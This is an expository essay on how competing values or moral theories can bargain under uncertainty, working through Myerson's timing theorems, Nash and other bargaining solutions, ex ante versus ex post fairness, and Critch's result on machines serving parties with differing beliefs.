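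Many other plans also benefit both values. If A gets nothing in the small world and a share s of the large one, the expected utilities are 49.5s for A and 1 − s/2 for B. Both values do better than under the even split when s is between about 0.505 and 1. A higher s is better for A and worse for B, so knowing that both can gain doesn't tell us how to divide the gains.

Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* offers one way to choose an agreement. It gives each theory a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in it, and asks what contracts the theories' imagined representatives would make. The method considers only agreements that leave nobody worse off than no agreement would, and that nobody could improve on without a loss to someone else. A party's satisfaction with an agreement is the fraction of these agreements that the party likes no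 better than that one. The method picks the agreement that makes the least satisfied party's score as high as possible. In the two-world example, this is the midpoint, s ≈ 0.75, with expected utilities of about 37.25 and 0.62. The better-known Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains, gives the same result here.

A weighted sum can't single out such a compromise in this example. If B's weight is 1 and A's is between 1/99 and 1, all the effort goes to B in the small world and to A in the large one. If A's weight is exactly 1/99, every division of effort in the large world scores the same, including splits of 90 to 10 and 75 to 25, so the agent would have to write the shares into its plan directly. If effort had diminishing returns, different weights could lead to different compromises.

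### When early weights leave one value worse off

The early range weights don't harm B in this example only because the two worlds are equally likely. Suppose the large world has probability 0.99. A's expected utility from full effort is then 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 99 = 98.02, so the agent divides A by 98.02 and B by 1. In the large world, full effort for A adds 99/98.02 ≈ 1.01 and full effort for B adds 1, so all the effort still goes to A. B gets effort only in the small world, so its expected utility is 0.01 instead of the 0.5 it would get from an even split after the agent learns which world it is in. A's expected utility rises from 49.01 to 98.01.

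More generally, let p be the probability of the large world. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, A's divisor, 1 + 98p, is between 1 and 99, so early range weights favour A in the large world and B in the small one. B's expected utility is then 1 − p instead of 1/2, and A's is 99p instead of (1 + 98p)/2. Both values gain if p is between 0.01 and 0.5, but A loses if p is lower and B loses if it is higher.

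Agreements that benefit both values still exist when p is 0.99, but they achieve much less. If A gives up the small world, its share of the large one can rise only from 0.5 to about 0.505 before B falls below its original 0.5. The most that A can gain without a loss to B is 0.49, because there is little uncertainty left to trade over. Fixing the weights early makes a mutually beneficial agreement possible, but range normalisation doesn't guarantee each value at least what it would get without an agreement. An agent that wants every value to gain has to add that condition.

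### Trading influence between people

Values can also trade influence over different people. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum describes someone who doesn't yet know how influential they will be. They have some credence in a deontological theory, on which the most important thing is not to break moral rules oneself, and some in an aggregative theory, which adds up an action's effects on everybody. Anyone can lie or steal, so influence over each person's conduct matters equally under the deontological theory, while under the aggregative theory it matters in proportion to the person's impact.

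The post assumes that impact has a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve and a few people have far more impact than most. By its figures, the least influential 75% of people account for 75% of what matters to the deontological theory but only about 38% of total impact. The two theories might therefore agree that the deontological theory will guide the person if they end up in the bottom three-quarters, and the aggregative theory if they end up in the top quarter.

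The post doesn't give the spread of the distribution, but the standard formula shows what the figure requires. If the logarithm of impact has standard deviation σ, the bottom 75% of people have a share of total impact equal to

Φ(0.674 − σ)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. When σ is 1, the share is 37%, and a σ of about 0.98 gives the post's 38%. The result is sensitive to this choice. When σ is 0.5 the share is 57%, and when σ is 2 it is only 9%.

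With the post's figures, the trade secures 75% of what matters according to the deontological theory and 62% of what matters according to the aggregative theory. Both do better than if each had half the influence over every person. But if σ is below about 0.67, the top quarter accounts for less than half of total impact, and the aggregative theory does better without the trade. If each theory's influence without the trade would instead be proportional to its credence, the post's trade benefits both only when the aggregative theory's credence is between 25% and 62%.

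The bargain could include other theories. One that valued influence by the square root of a person's impact would fall between the two. A British nationalist theory and a Korean nationalist theory could each have control where that would most benefit its own country. The post also applies the idea to the size of the universe, and suggests that such a deal might include heavy spending on physics research to find out which theory should be in control.

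One consequence is that ordinary people would mostly follow moral rules, while leaders would maximise total welfare and pay little attention to their own violations. This assumes that a lie is equally bad whoever tells it. Under a deontological theory that treated a leader's lies as worse, giving up the top quarter would be worthwhile only on better terms.

### How information can destroy the chance to trade

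All these trades depend on being agreed before the facts are known. Suppose hail will destroy the harvest of one of two farms, each equally likely to be hit, and the other farm will harvest 100 sacks of grain. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks they get. Without an agreement, each farmer has an expected utility of ½ × √100 = 5. If they agree to split the surviving harvest equally, each is sure of 50 sacks and a utility of about 7.07.

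Now suppose an accurate forecast identifies the unlucky farm before the farmers agree to share. The other farmer then has no reason to share. Each farmer's expected utility, judged before the forecast, is back to 5, so free and accurate information has made both worse off. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, who described it in 1971. The forecast could still be worth having if it let the farmers save enough of the crop to outweigh the loss of insurance.

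The farmers trade because they dislike risk, whereas A and B trade because they value effort differently in the two worlds, but neither trade is possible once the facts are known. If the agent already knows that the world is large, any extra effort for A is a loss for B, and A's share of the small world can't make up for it. No change to the even split can then help one value without harming the other, although both could have done better by agreeing before the size was known. The agent must still learn the size after the agreement, because the plan treats the two worlds differently.

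Lloyd gives an example in which one moral theory insures another. A person with equal credence in two theories has 100 units of a resource to spend now on goods G and H. There is a 20% chance that they will later receive another 100 units to spend on goods I and J. If g, h, i and j are the amounts spent on each, the theories' utilities are

U₁ = 2g + h + i − 16j

U₂ = g + 2h − 6i + j

Without an agreement, each theory's half goes to its own favourites, and the expected utilities are 0 and 100. Spending the second theory's 50 units on J would be a large loss according to the first. In Lloyd's solution, the first theory's present 50 units go to H, which the second theory prefers, in return for a commitment to spend 25.21 of the second theory's later 50 units on I. The expected utilities rise to 35.71 and 114.71.

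If the extra 100 units arrive, Lloyd thinks the person should replace this contract with the one the theories would have made if they had known about the extra units from the start. This reduces total spending on I from 75.21 to 55.04. Otherwise, in Lloyd's words, "the dead hand of her past evidence" would govern the person. Lloyd has also proposed this rule as a solution to Dai's puzzle, since it frees people from deals that made sense only because their evidence was poor.

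The rule has a serious drawback, because it reduces the first theory's insurance benefit after that theory has already given something up for it. If a person buys H now and later applies Lloyd's rule, the first theory's expected utility is 100 + 0.2 × (55.04 − 16 × 44.96) = −32.86, compared with 0 without any contract. The second theory's expected utility rises to 142.94. In the two-world example, the rule restores the even split, because A and B would have had nothing to trade if they had known the size from the start.

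### Deciding one choice at a time or all at once

Trades over time also require the agent to consider several choices together. A commenter on Dai's 2014 post thought this created a dilemma for the moral parliament. If the parliament decides one action at a time, with a new distribution of votes each time, its delegates can't trade influence now for influence later. The person may then make a series of choices that is worse by every theory than another series they could have made. If the parliament instead chooses a policy for all time, it becomes even harder to use, and it has to allow for changes in the person's credences as they learn more about ethics. The commenter suggested giving the policy a branch for every way the credences might change, weighted by its probability. This would be messier still, but the commenter guessed that deciding everything at once was better.

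Lloyd gives an example of a trade that a parliament would miss if it decided one choice at a time. Two equally credible theories each control 50 units of a resource today and another 50 tomorrow. Today's units can buy D or E, and tomorrow's can buy E or F. The first theory's utility is 10d + 2e + f and the second's is d + 2e + 10f, where d, e and f are the units spent on each good, so today's choice matters more to the first theory and tomorrow's to the second. If each theory spends its own units as it prefers on each day, both have a utility of 750. If they spend everything on D today and everything on F tomorrow, both have 1,100.

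Newberry and Ord face the same dilemma. When the parliament treats decisions separately, each theory's power depends only on its credence. The delegates then have no reason to concede an early decision that matters little to them in exchange for a later one that matters a lot. The problem shrinks as the parliament considers more decisions together, and it disappears if a single meeting covers every choice the person could ever face. But they think a decision that broad would be too complex to offer much practical guidance. They compare the dilemma to the choice between narrow and broad normalisation.

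Newberry and Ord suggest a common-sense compromise in which a person convenes the parliament for decisions with significant moral stakes and reasonably well-defined options. They leave open exactly when to convene it and when it may repeal its earlier policies, so they don't say whether a theory that gave up influence before a discovery can get it back afterwards.

Another commenter on Dai's post argued that the delegates should make their deals conditional on future discoveries. If they can trade, they could agree on a single goal for the person to follow from then on, which would formally end the moral uncertainty. This would be a good idea only if the goal responded to whatever the person later learned. The delegates would therefore do better to specify where resources should go under each possible discovery than to transfer them regardless of what happens. The negotiated plan in the two-world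 example does this by setting one division of effort for the small world and another for the large one.

Conditional deals don't remove Dai's puzzle, however, because Tom and Eve's deal is already conditional. A further comment pointed out that Eve's delegates always want Tom's to have less power, while Tom's delegates will gladly give up power in a short future for more in an open-ended one. Both sides would therefore support a deal that left Tom's delegates with little say if the future turned out to be short. Dai said the puzzle had made him more sceptical of the moral parliament, but thought it might count against other approaches to moral uncertainty too. If an approach rules out such trades, a person may choose one option even though every theory they believe in considers another at least as good, but allowing the trades means that a theory can lose nearly all its influence in the world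 where the person actually lives.

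## What the theorems say about deciding before or after uncertainty resolves

Agreeing before uncertainty resolves can help every value or harm one of them, depending on the rule that sets the terms. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved two theorems about which rules ensure that early agreement harms no value. Few rules do, and the best-known bargaining solutions are not among them.

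### Myerson's framework

The framework represents a decision only by the utilities it could produce. With two parties, each option is a pair of utilities (a, b), and a choice problem is the set S of all attainable pairs. S is convex, meaning that any mixture of two attainable pairs is also attainable, for example by a lottery. It is also comprehensive, meaning that the parties can always throw utility away. A choice rule f picks one pair, f(S), from each set S.

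Suppose the parties will face problem S with probability λ and problem T with probability 1 − λ. If they wait to find out which, and then apply the rule f, their expected utilities are λf(S) + (1 − λ)f(T). If they decide now, they can plan a different action for each problem, so they can reach λs + (1 − λ)t for any s in S and t in T. These expected utilities form the set λS + (1 − λ)T, and applying the rule to it gives f(λS + (1 − λ)T).

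In an example with a windfall, two parties, A and B, get nothing unless they agree. In state 1, they have one unit of utility to divide. In state 2, A can get 2 units, but B can get none. Each state has probability 1/2. If the parties plan ahead, they only have to decide how to divide the unit in state 1. Giving it all to A produces expected utilities of (1.5, 0), and giving it all to B produces (1, 0.5). The efficient plans lie on the straight line between these two points.

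### Rules for which timing makes no difference

A rule is linear if deciding now and waiting always give the same result:

f(λS + (1 − λ)T) = λf(S) + (1 − λ)f(T)

Myerson's linearity theorem is that every linear and Pareto-optimal rule is utilitarian, meaning that it always picks a point with the highest weighted sum, using the same weights for every problem.

The proof uses the mixed set M = λS + (1 − λ)T. Because M is convex and f(M) is Pareto optimal, f(M) maximises some weighted sum over M. By linearity, f(M) = λf(S) + (1 − λ)f(T). If S contained a point with a higher weighted sum than f(S), replacing f(S) with that point would give a point in M with a higher weighted sum than f(M), which is impossible. The same holds for T, so f(S) and f(T) both maximise a sum with the same weights. This argument works for any finite number of problems, and a limiting argument extends it to all of them.

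Linearity plays the same role here as the independence axiom does in Harsanyi's theorem. *Catastrophic Risk and Egalitarian Principles for Risk Transfer Mechanisms* (Prettenthaler 2008) connects the two results by proving that a choice rule is linear if it comes from a social ranking that satisfies independence and Harsanyi's other conditions.

Fixed weights alone do not guarantee linearity, because the way ties are broken also matters. With equal weights in the windfall example, all divisions of the unit in state 1 tie, as do all efficient plans. Always choosing the midpoint of the tied options gives (1.25, 0.25) both before and after the news. Choosing the tied option closest to equality gives (1, 0.5) before the news but (1.25, 0.25) after it. Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) worked out which ways of breaking ties keep a two-party utilitarian rule linear.

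### Rules under which nobody loses by deciding early

We might accept a rule that gives different results at different dates if everyone prefers the earlier date. Myerson calls such a rule concave:

f(λS + (1 − λ)T) ≥ λf(S) + (1 − λ)f(T)

The inequality has to hold for each party separately. Myerson, quoted by Prettenthaler, says that timing can then matter but "would never be a cause for dispute", since everyone would agree that planning ahead is better.

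The concavity theorem adds the condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that removing options that weren't chosen doesn't change the choice. Myerson proved that a concave, Pareto-optimal rule that satisfies this condition must be either utilitarian or egalitarian.

In its simplest form, an egalitarian rule gives both parties the same gain and makes that gain as large as possible. Such a rule is concave because, if both parties can have x in problem S and y in problem T, planning ahead can give both at least λx + (1 − λ)y. In the windfall example, waiting gives each party 0.5 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, because B can't have anything there. Each party's expected utility is therefore 0.25. If they plan ahead, B can take the whole unit in state 1 and A can take one of the two units in state 2, so each expects 0.5.

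The parties agree about timing under this rule, but it wastes both units in state 2 if they wait and one of them if they plan ahead. It is Pareto optimal only in the weak sense that no alternative is better for both parties. *Egalitarianism under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, 2010) gives the usual remedy as the lex-min rule, which first helps the worst-off party as much as possible and then the next worst-off. This rule gives A both units in state 2, but the parties again disagree about timing. Their expected utilities are (1.25, 0.25) if they wait and (1, 0.5) if they plan ahead, so A would rather wait and B would rather plan ahead.

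The example also suggests why so few rules are concave. Suppose a rule divides the unit equally in state 1 and lets A keep both units in state 2. The average of these results, (1.25, 0.25), is already an efficient plan, so no other plan is at least as good for both parties. A concave rule must therefore choose this plan in advance, and the same would be true if A's windfall were 200 units instead of 2. It can't give B more of the disputed unit because A expects to be rich. A sum with fixed weights divides the disputed unit in this way, without regard to A's windfall. A rule that takes the windfall into account must give up something else, and the egalitarian rule gives up the windfall itself.

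### Why Nash bargaining depends on the date

The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, lies between these two extremes. If the parties would get d₁ to dₙ without an agreement, it picks the outcome x with the highest product of gains:

(x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂) … (xₙ − dₙ)

For two parties, the Nash bargaining solution is the only one that is Pareto optimal, treats symmetric parties alike, doesn't depend on the units of utility and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) notes that it also emerges from models of bargaining between parties who either discount the future or fear that talks will break down.

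In the windfall example, Nash bargaining after the news gives each party half the unit in state 1. There is nothing to bargain over in state 2, so A takes both units. The expected utilities are 1.25 for A and 0.25 for B, and their product is 0.3125. If the parties bargain before the news, the product is highest, at 0.5, when B gets the whole unit in state 1, which gives A 1 and B 0.5. Waiting gains A 0.25 and loses B 0.25. If both know that they will use Nash bargaining, A will put off the talks until the news arrives, and B will want to settle before then.

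This result arises because the news changes the parties' weights. On a convex set, the Nash solution also maximises a weighted sum in which each party's weight is 1 divided by its own gain. Before the news, A already expects 1 unit from state 2, and at the solution A's expected gain is twice B's, so A's weight is half of B's. Once the parties learn they are in state 1, their gains are equal, and so are their weights.

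The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution of 1975, the main rival to Nash's, is also sensitive to timing. It gives both parties the same fraction of the most each could get. Before the news, A could get at most 1.5 and B at most 0.5, so the solution gives them three-quarters of these amounts, or (1.125, 0.375). After the news, it gives the same result as Nash bargaining, so A again prefers to wait.

### Weighted sums with recomputed weights

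The linearity theorem does not justify every weighted sum. In *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, Pivato studies a rule that applies range normalisation separately to each problem and then maximises the sum.

The windfall example needs a small change to test this rule without ties. Suppose that in state 1 each party's utility is the square root of its share of the unit. After the news, both ranges in state 1 are 1, and the sum is highest when each party gets half. Before the news, A's expected utility runs from 0 to 1.5 and B's from 0 to 0.5. If x is A's share of the unit, the parties now maximise

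√x / 3 + √(1 − x)

apart from a constant. The best value of x is 1/10. A can therefore raise its share from a tenth to a half by waiting, although the rule is a weighted sum at both dates.

With fixed equal weights, A's share would be one half whether the parties decided before or after the news. If they calculated range weights before the news and kept them, A's share would be a tenth in the plan and still a tenth when state 1 arrived. Fixing the weights early prevents any dispute after they are in place, but the parties could still disagree about when to fix them, since A would also want to postpone that date.

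Baris, in *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* (2018), derived Pivato's rule, known as relative utilitarianism, by replacing Nash's independence condition with a weak form of linearity. Peitler, in *Rational Bargaining* (2024), interprets Baris's condition as a kind of dynamic consistency, meaning that the parties still prefer to carry out the later steps of a plan when those steps arrive. The condition must be weaker than full linearity, because relative utilitarianism fails full linearity in the square-root case. But if the ratio of A's range to B's is the same in every state, the plan as a whole has that ratio too, and recomputing the weights changes nothing. Timing becomes a problem when news multiplies the stakes for one value and not the other, as in the two-world example. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) reaches the same bargaining solution from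 a rule whose weights depend on the menu of options, so the same qualification applies.

Nash, Kalai and Smorodinsky all wanted a solution that doesn't depend on the units of utility, but a sum with fixed weights does depend on them. A Pareto-optimal rule can be both linear and independent of units only if one party has all the weight. Parties who want everyone to have a say and no disputes about timing therefore need a common unit. If they can't compare their utilities directly, they can set the unit using the options at one date and keep it from then on.

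A fixed unit doesn't guarantee a balanced result. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) gives an example in which each party could get at most 1. The parties can choose (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, ε) or any mixture of these, where ε is a tiny positive number. The sum of utilities is highest at (1, ε), so the utilitarian solution gives almost everything to one party. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give each party about half.

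### The Perles–Maschler solution

Micha Perles and Michael Maschler designed a bargaining solution in 1981 to avoid disputes about timing without fixing a common unit. They wanted it to be super-additive, meaning that no party gets less from settling two problems together than it would get in total from settling them separately. Because the solution doesn't depend on units, super-additivity also makes it concave.

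If b = g(a) describes the efficient outcomes and m is the most that A can get, the solution gives A the amount a* for which

∫₀^{a*} √(−g′(a)) da = ∫_{a*}^{m} √(−g′(a)) da

Each small step along the curve raises one party's utility and lowers the other's. The formula measures the size of a step by the square root of the product of the gain and the loss, and picks the point halfway along the curve by this measure. Doubling A's utility scale multiplies the size of every step by √2, so the halfway point does not move.

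In the windfall example, the attainable set before the news has a flat edge, along which A's expected utility rises from 0 to 1 without lowering B's. Because B loses nothing along this edge, it adds nothing to the formula, and the halfway point is the midpoint of the line from (1, 0.5) to (1.5, 0), at (1.25, 0.25). The solution gives the same result after the news, so neither party has a reason to hurry or delay the decision.

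This doesn't contradict the concavity theorem, because the Perles–Maschler solution violates independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an unchosen stretch of the curve moves the halfway point. The solution can also require one party to sacrifice a lot for a very small gain to the other. Steinerberger gives a family of problems in which both parties could have nearly everything. In one of these problems, the parties can reach (0.9999, 0.99), but the solution is roughly (0.55, 0.995), so one party gives up 0.45 to raise the other's utility by less than 0.005.

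### Efficiency at three stages

Timing also matters when each party has private information. Holmstrom and Myerson compare decision rules, which specify an outcome for every combination of private information, at three stages. One rule dominates another ex ante if, before learning anything, every party expects to do at least as well under it and some party expects to do better. It dominates at the interim stage, when each party knows only its own information, if every party expects to do at least as well whatever it has learned, and some party expects to do better given something it could have learned. It dominates ex post if every party does at least as well in every possible state and some party does better in at least one. A rule is efficient at a given stage if no feasible rule dominates it at that stage.

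If one rule is better than another ex post, it is also better at the interim stage, because an average of gains is a gain, and better ex ante for the same reason. Ex ante efficiency is therefore the most demanding standard. Every ex ante efficient rule is interim efficient, and every interim efficient rule is ex post efficient, but neither statement holds in reverse.

Suppose two farmers dislike risk, and each farmer's harvest depends on the quality of his field and on where the rain falls. If each keeps his own harvest, the result is efficient ex post, since any transfer would make one of them worse off. After each has inspected his own field, they can still insure each other against the rain, and both may gain regardless of what they found. But it is too late for them to insure each other against a poor field, as with the hail forecast.

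The three standards also differ in how far the weights may vary. If the set of feasible rules is convex, every ex ante efficient rule maximises a weighted sum of expected utilities with one weight for each party. An interim efficient rule may give a party a different weight for each thing it could have learned about itself, and an ex post efficient rule may use different weights in every state. In the two-world example, renormalising changes the relative weights between the two worlds and produces an even split, which is efficient ex post but not ex ante. Fixing range weights early produces an ex ante efficient plan, even when it leaves B worse off than the even split would.

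Because parties may also misreport what they know, the incentive versions of these standards consider only rules under which honesty is in everyone's interest. De Clippel studies the requirement that nobody lose when new options become available to a group. At the interim stage, this requirement can conflict with incentive efficiency even if the parties can compensate each other with money. De Clippel attributes the conflict to the parties deciding when they already know different things, and shows that, where such compensation is possible, the conflict would disappear if they decided ex ante.

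Someone who has to judge at the interim stage can still reach the ex ante answer. De Clippel reports a result by Klaus Nehring, who looked for an interim ranking that respects unanimity among the parties, given what each one knows, and agrees with the utilitarian ranking whenever that ranking is the same in every state. Such an interim ranking exists only if the parties' beliefs could have come from a common prior, a single probability distribution they all held before receiving their private information. The only ranking that then meets both conditions is the sum of ex ante expected utilities. De Clippel found that the same approach fails for most common priors if the ranking favours transfers from better-off to worse-off parties.

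### Unanimity before and after the facts

In *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato distinguish two Pareto principles. The ex ante principle respects unanimous preferences about prospects, and the ex post principle respects unanimous preferences about outcomes. On the corresponding ex ante approach to judging social welfare, we calculate each party's expected utility and then combine the results. On the ex post approach, we combine the parties' utilities in each state and then take the expected value. Both approaches give the same result if we add utilities with fixed weights and the parties assign the same probabilities to the states. They can diverge if the parties' beliefs differ or if the rule for combining utilities favours equality.

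Prettenthaler gives an example of the effect of equality. Two residents face a 5% chance of a disaster, and their society has adopted a building programme with the following results:

| | No disaster | Disaster | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First resident | 500 | 1,000 | 525 |
| Second resident | 1,000 | 400 | 970 |

After a disaster, the society could make a transfer that leaves both residents with 500. An egalitarian who looks at expected utilities will plan not to make the transfer, because it would lower the expected utility of the first resident, who has the worse prospects, from 525 to 500. But if the disaster happens, the second resident has only 400, so the same egalitarian will then want to make the transfer. A utilitarian will plan not to make it and keep to that plan, because total utility is 1,400 without the transfer and 1,000 with it.

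Egalitarians can avoid this reversal by judging ex post from the start. The average utility of whoever turns out worse off is 0.95 × 500 + 0.05 × 400 = 495 without the transfer and 500 with it. They therefore plan to make the transfer and still want to make it after a disaster, so egalitarians can be dynamically consistent. Linearity is a stronger condition because it requires ex ante and ex post judgments to agree, and only utilitarian rules satisfy it.

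The economist Peter Hammond used dynamic consistency to defend the ex post approach in the early 1980s. Prettenthaler accepts it for disaster relief, but points out that a society that gives priority to the worst-off victims can't fully respect people's own attitudes to risk. Some people would forgo insurance for lower costs, and the society would have to protect them anyway.

### Diamond's objection

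In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theorem with an example that also applies to any sum with fixed weights. Only one of two people, Alice and Bob, can have a benefit worth 1 unit of utility. We can toss a coin for it or give it to Alice.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin: Alice, Bob | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Give it to Alice: Alice, Bob | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The expected sum of utilities is 1 in both cases, so a utilitarian with equal weights is indifferent. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a "fair shake". If he was right, equal prospects have value apart from the results.

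The objection is a problem for non-utilitarians too, because it doesn't depend on adding up utilities. Suppose we think it equally good for Alice or Bob to have the benefit. Then the two options are equally good however the coin lands, so they seem to be equally good overall. Anyone who prefers the toss has to reject this inference. Mongin and Pivato therefore treat the example as a conflict between two kinds of egalitarianism, one concerned with people's prospects and the other with how they end up.

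Harsanyi replied in 1975 that social decisions should meet the same standards of rationality as personal ones. Amartya Sen answered that this begs the question, since the example is meant to test those standards. Harsanyi also argued that Alice and Bob have already taken part in a "great lottery of life", in which either could have been born in the other's position. On this view, giving the benefit to Alice is already the result of a fair lottery, so another toss adds nothing. Simon Grant and colleagues responded in 2010 that we can reasonably treat lotteries over identities differently from lotteries over outcomes. Bob might also object that he never had a chance he could recognise as his own.

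Peitler argues that much of the coin toss's appeal comes from features the example is supposed to leave out. People may care about the procedure, so that losing a public toss hurts less than seeing the benefit go straight to someone else. The toss then leads to better outcomes, so expected utility theory allows us to prefer it. A toss is also an obvious way to break a tie, and it prevents a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. To exclude these reasons, Peitler suggests imagining the arbitrator tosses the coin in secret. Some people may still think a secret toss is fairer to Bob, but no weighted sum of expected utilities can rank it above both direct allocations, because its value is the average of theirs. The same reasoning counts against the Nash solution, which recommends the coin toss.

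A preference for tossing also raises a problem of timing, because if Bob loses, he can ask for another toss for the same reason he wanted the first. The economist Mark Machina tried to solve this problem.

### Fairness in how things turn out

Another objection to early agreements comes from judging fairness by results. Myerson illustrates concavity with two people who prefer a fair toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) to a certain (4, 4), because the toss gives each an expected 5. Prettenthaler doubts that a true egalitarian would accept the toss, since one of the two is certain to end up with nothing. Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, whose work Mongin and Pivato discuss, similarly advise policymakers to "focus on the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects".

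Judging ex post can conflict with what everyone wants in advance. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, a fair coin toss determines which of two people gets 9 units of utility and which gets 81. Under a second plan, the toss determines who gets 25 and who gets 64. Each person's expected utility is 45 under the first plan and 44.5 under the second, so both prefer the first. But if we value each outcome by adding the square roots of the two utilities, which favours equality, the first plan scores 3 + 9 = 12 however the coin lands, and the second scores 5 + 8 = 13. Someone who judges ex post in this way will choose the plan that both people consider worse.

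The economist Marc Fleurbaey defended a version of the ex post approach in 2010. For each state, we find the utility level that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. We then average these levels over the states. With the square-root measure, the level is 36 for the plan with 9 and 81, and 42.25 for the plan with 25 and 64. Fleurbaey's rule follows unanimous advance preferences when there is no risk or when everyone is sure to end up equal. In other cases it can overrule them, on the ground that a gain in everyone's expected utility may come from making someone very badly off. Diamond's objection still applies, because the rule ranks the coin toss and the direct gift to Alice equally.

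As a compromise, Thibault Gajdos and Eric Maurin proposed a weighted average of an ex ante and an ex post measure of equality. Fleurbaey warned that such averages can have the faults of both, rejecting a plan that everyone prefers in advance or one that is better in every state.

The negotiated plan in the two-world example does well by the ex ante standard and badly by the ex post one. A gets none of the effort in the small world and nine-tenths of the effort in the large one, so each world is very unequal. If A and B are two people, an ex post egalitarian has a reason to reopen the agreement if the world turns out to be the small one. That reason is weaker if A and B are moral theories in one person's mind, because a theory, unlike a person, isn't harmed by losing influence.

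## Fixed starting weights when the values come with different beliefs or discount rates

The timing results so far assume that the parties agree about the probabilities. If they disagree, or discount the future at different rates, an agent that keeps its starting weights must let its effective weights change, sometimes by a large factor. Holding the effective weights constant would give up gains that every party wanted at the start.

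### Critch's theorem

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties who jointly obtain a machine to act for them. Each party has a utility function and a model of the world, which gives a probability to anything the machine might observe. Before the machine starts, the parties choose a policy, which sets the machine's action after every possible history of observations and actions. Whether a policy is Pareto optimal depends on each party's expected utility, calculated with that party's own probabilities.

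Let h be the history so far, and let Pᵢ(h) be the probability that party i's model gave to the observations in h, given the machine's actions. Critch proved that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, it always chooses the action that maximises

w₁P₁(h)E₁[U₁ | h] + w₂P₂(h)E₂[U₂ | h]

where Eᵢ is the expectation by party i's own beliefs. Each party's effective weight is therefore its starting weight times the probability that its beliefs gave to what the machine has observed. A party gains influence when its model predicts the observations better than the other party's model does.

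If the two models always give the same probabilities, P₁(h) and P₂(h) cancel and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum. The models agree in this way in the two-world example, so A's effective weight changes only because the stakes for A change. When beliefs differ, the number multiplying each utility also changes, even if the stakes stay the same.

### A fictional agent who is unsure whose side is right

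The proof has three steps. First, the parties can choose between policies by lottery, so the set of attainable pairs of expected utilities is convex. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises a weighted sum, w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂], as in Myerson's proof.

Second, Critch treats the weights as probabilities. A single hypothetical agent believes that someone has tossed a hidden coin, which lands heads with probability w₁. If it landed heads, the world works as party 1 believes and party 1's utility function is the right one to maximise. If it landed tails, the same is true of party 2. This agent's expected utility from any policy equals the weighted sum, so the agent's best policies are the Pareto-optimal ones.

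Third, the agent never sees the coin, but its observations are evidence about how the coin landed. By Bayes's rule, the probability of heads after history h is

w₁P₁(h) / (w₁P₁(h) + w₂P₂(h))

A single agent with a fixed utility function and fixed prior beliefs does best by maximising expected utility at each step, given what it has observed. Applying this to the imaginary agent gives the theorem.

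Neither real party needs to think that the facts bear on whose utility function is right. Critch calls the coin a fiction that creates a correlation between "is" and "ought". He adds that if a person's mind works roughly like such a mixture, a shift in the weights might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question.

### Betting on the colour of a cake

In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from the whole cake. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot and a 10% chance that it will look green, while Bob's probabilities are the reverse. Neither cares about the colour.

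An equal split gives Alice and Bob 20 each. They could instead agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this bet, so both prefer it to the equal split.

With equal starting weights, seeing red makes the effective weights 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob, a ratio of 9 to 1. The table scores the robot's options with the weights scaled to add up to 1.

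| Option | Weights 1 to 1 | Weights 9 to 1, after red |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to Alice | 15 | 27 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 |
| Whole cake to Bob | 15 | 3 |

A robot with constant effective weights can't carry out the bet. It gives Alice or Bob the whole cake only if that person's weight is at least twice the other's. Otherwise it splits the cake, whatever the colour. Critch checked every constant ratio of weights, including those that produce ties, and found that at least one party always expects 20 or less.

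The starting weights don't have to be exactly equal. The robot settles the bet the same way if Alice's share of the starting weight is between 2/11 and 9/11. But the robot gives Alice everything after red only if the two disagree enough. If each had confidence p in their own prediction, the ratio after red would be p/(1 − p), and p would have to be above 2/3. Each of them would also prefer the bet to an equal split only above that threshold.

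If Alice and Bob expected the robot to reset the weights to 1:1 after seeing the cake, they would expect an equal split. The reset would therefore lower each person's expected utility by 7 units, judged by their own beliefs.

### An agent on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent of this kind and tested it in FrozenLake, a computer game in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. Party 1 wanted the agent to reach the first of two goals and believed that every move would work as intended. Party 2 wanted it to reach the second goal and believed that each move had a 20% chance of sending the agent to an unintended neighbouring square.

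In a world where moves always worked, the agent first headed for party 2's goal, then turned towards party 1's goal after eight successful moves. Each success multiplied party 1's relative weight by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so eight successes raised it about sixfold. In a slippery world, the first move happened to fail. Party 1's model gave failure zero probability, so party 1 lost all its weight and the agent went to party 2's goal.

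No later evidence could have restored party 1's influence, since anything multiplied by zero is zero. A party that is sure of its predictions therefore risks losing all its influence if it is wrong, however large its starting weight.

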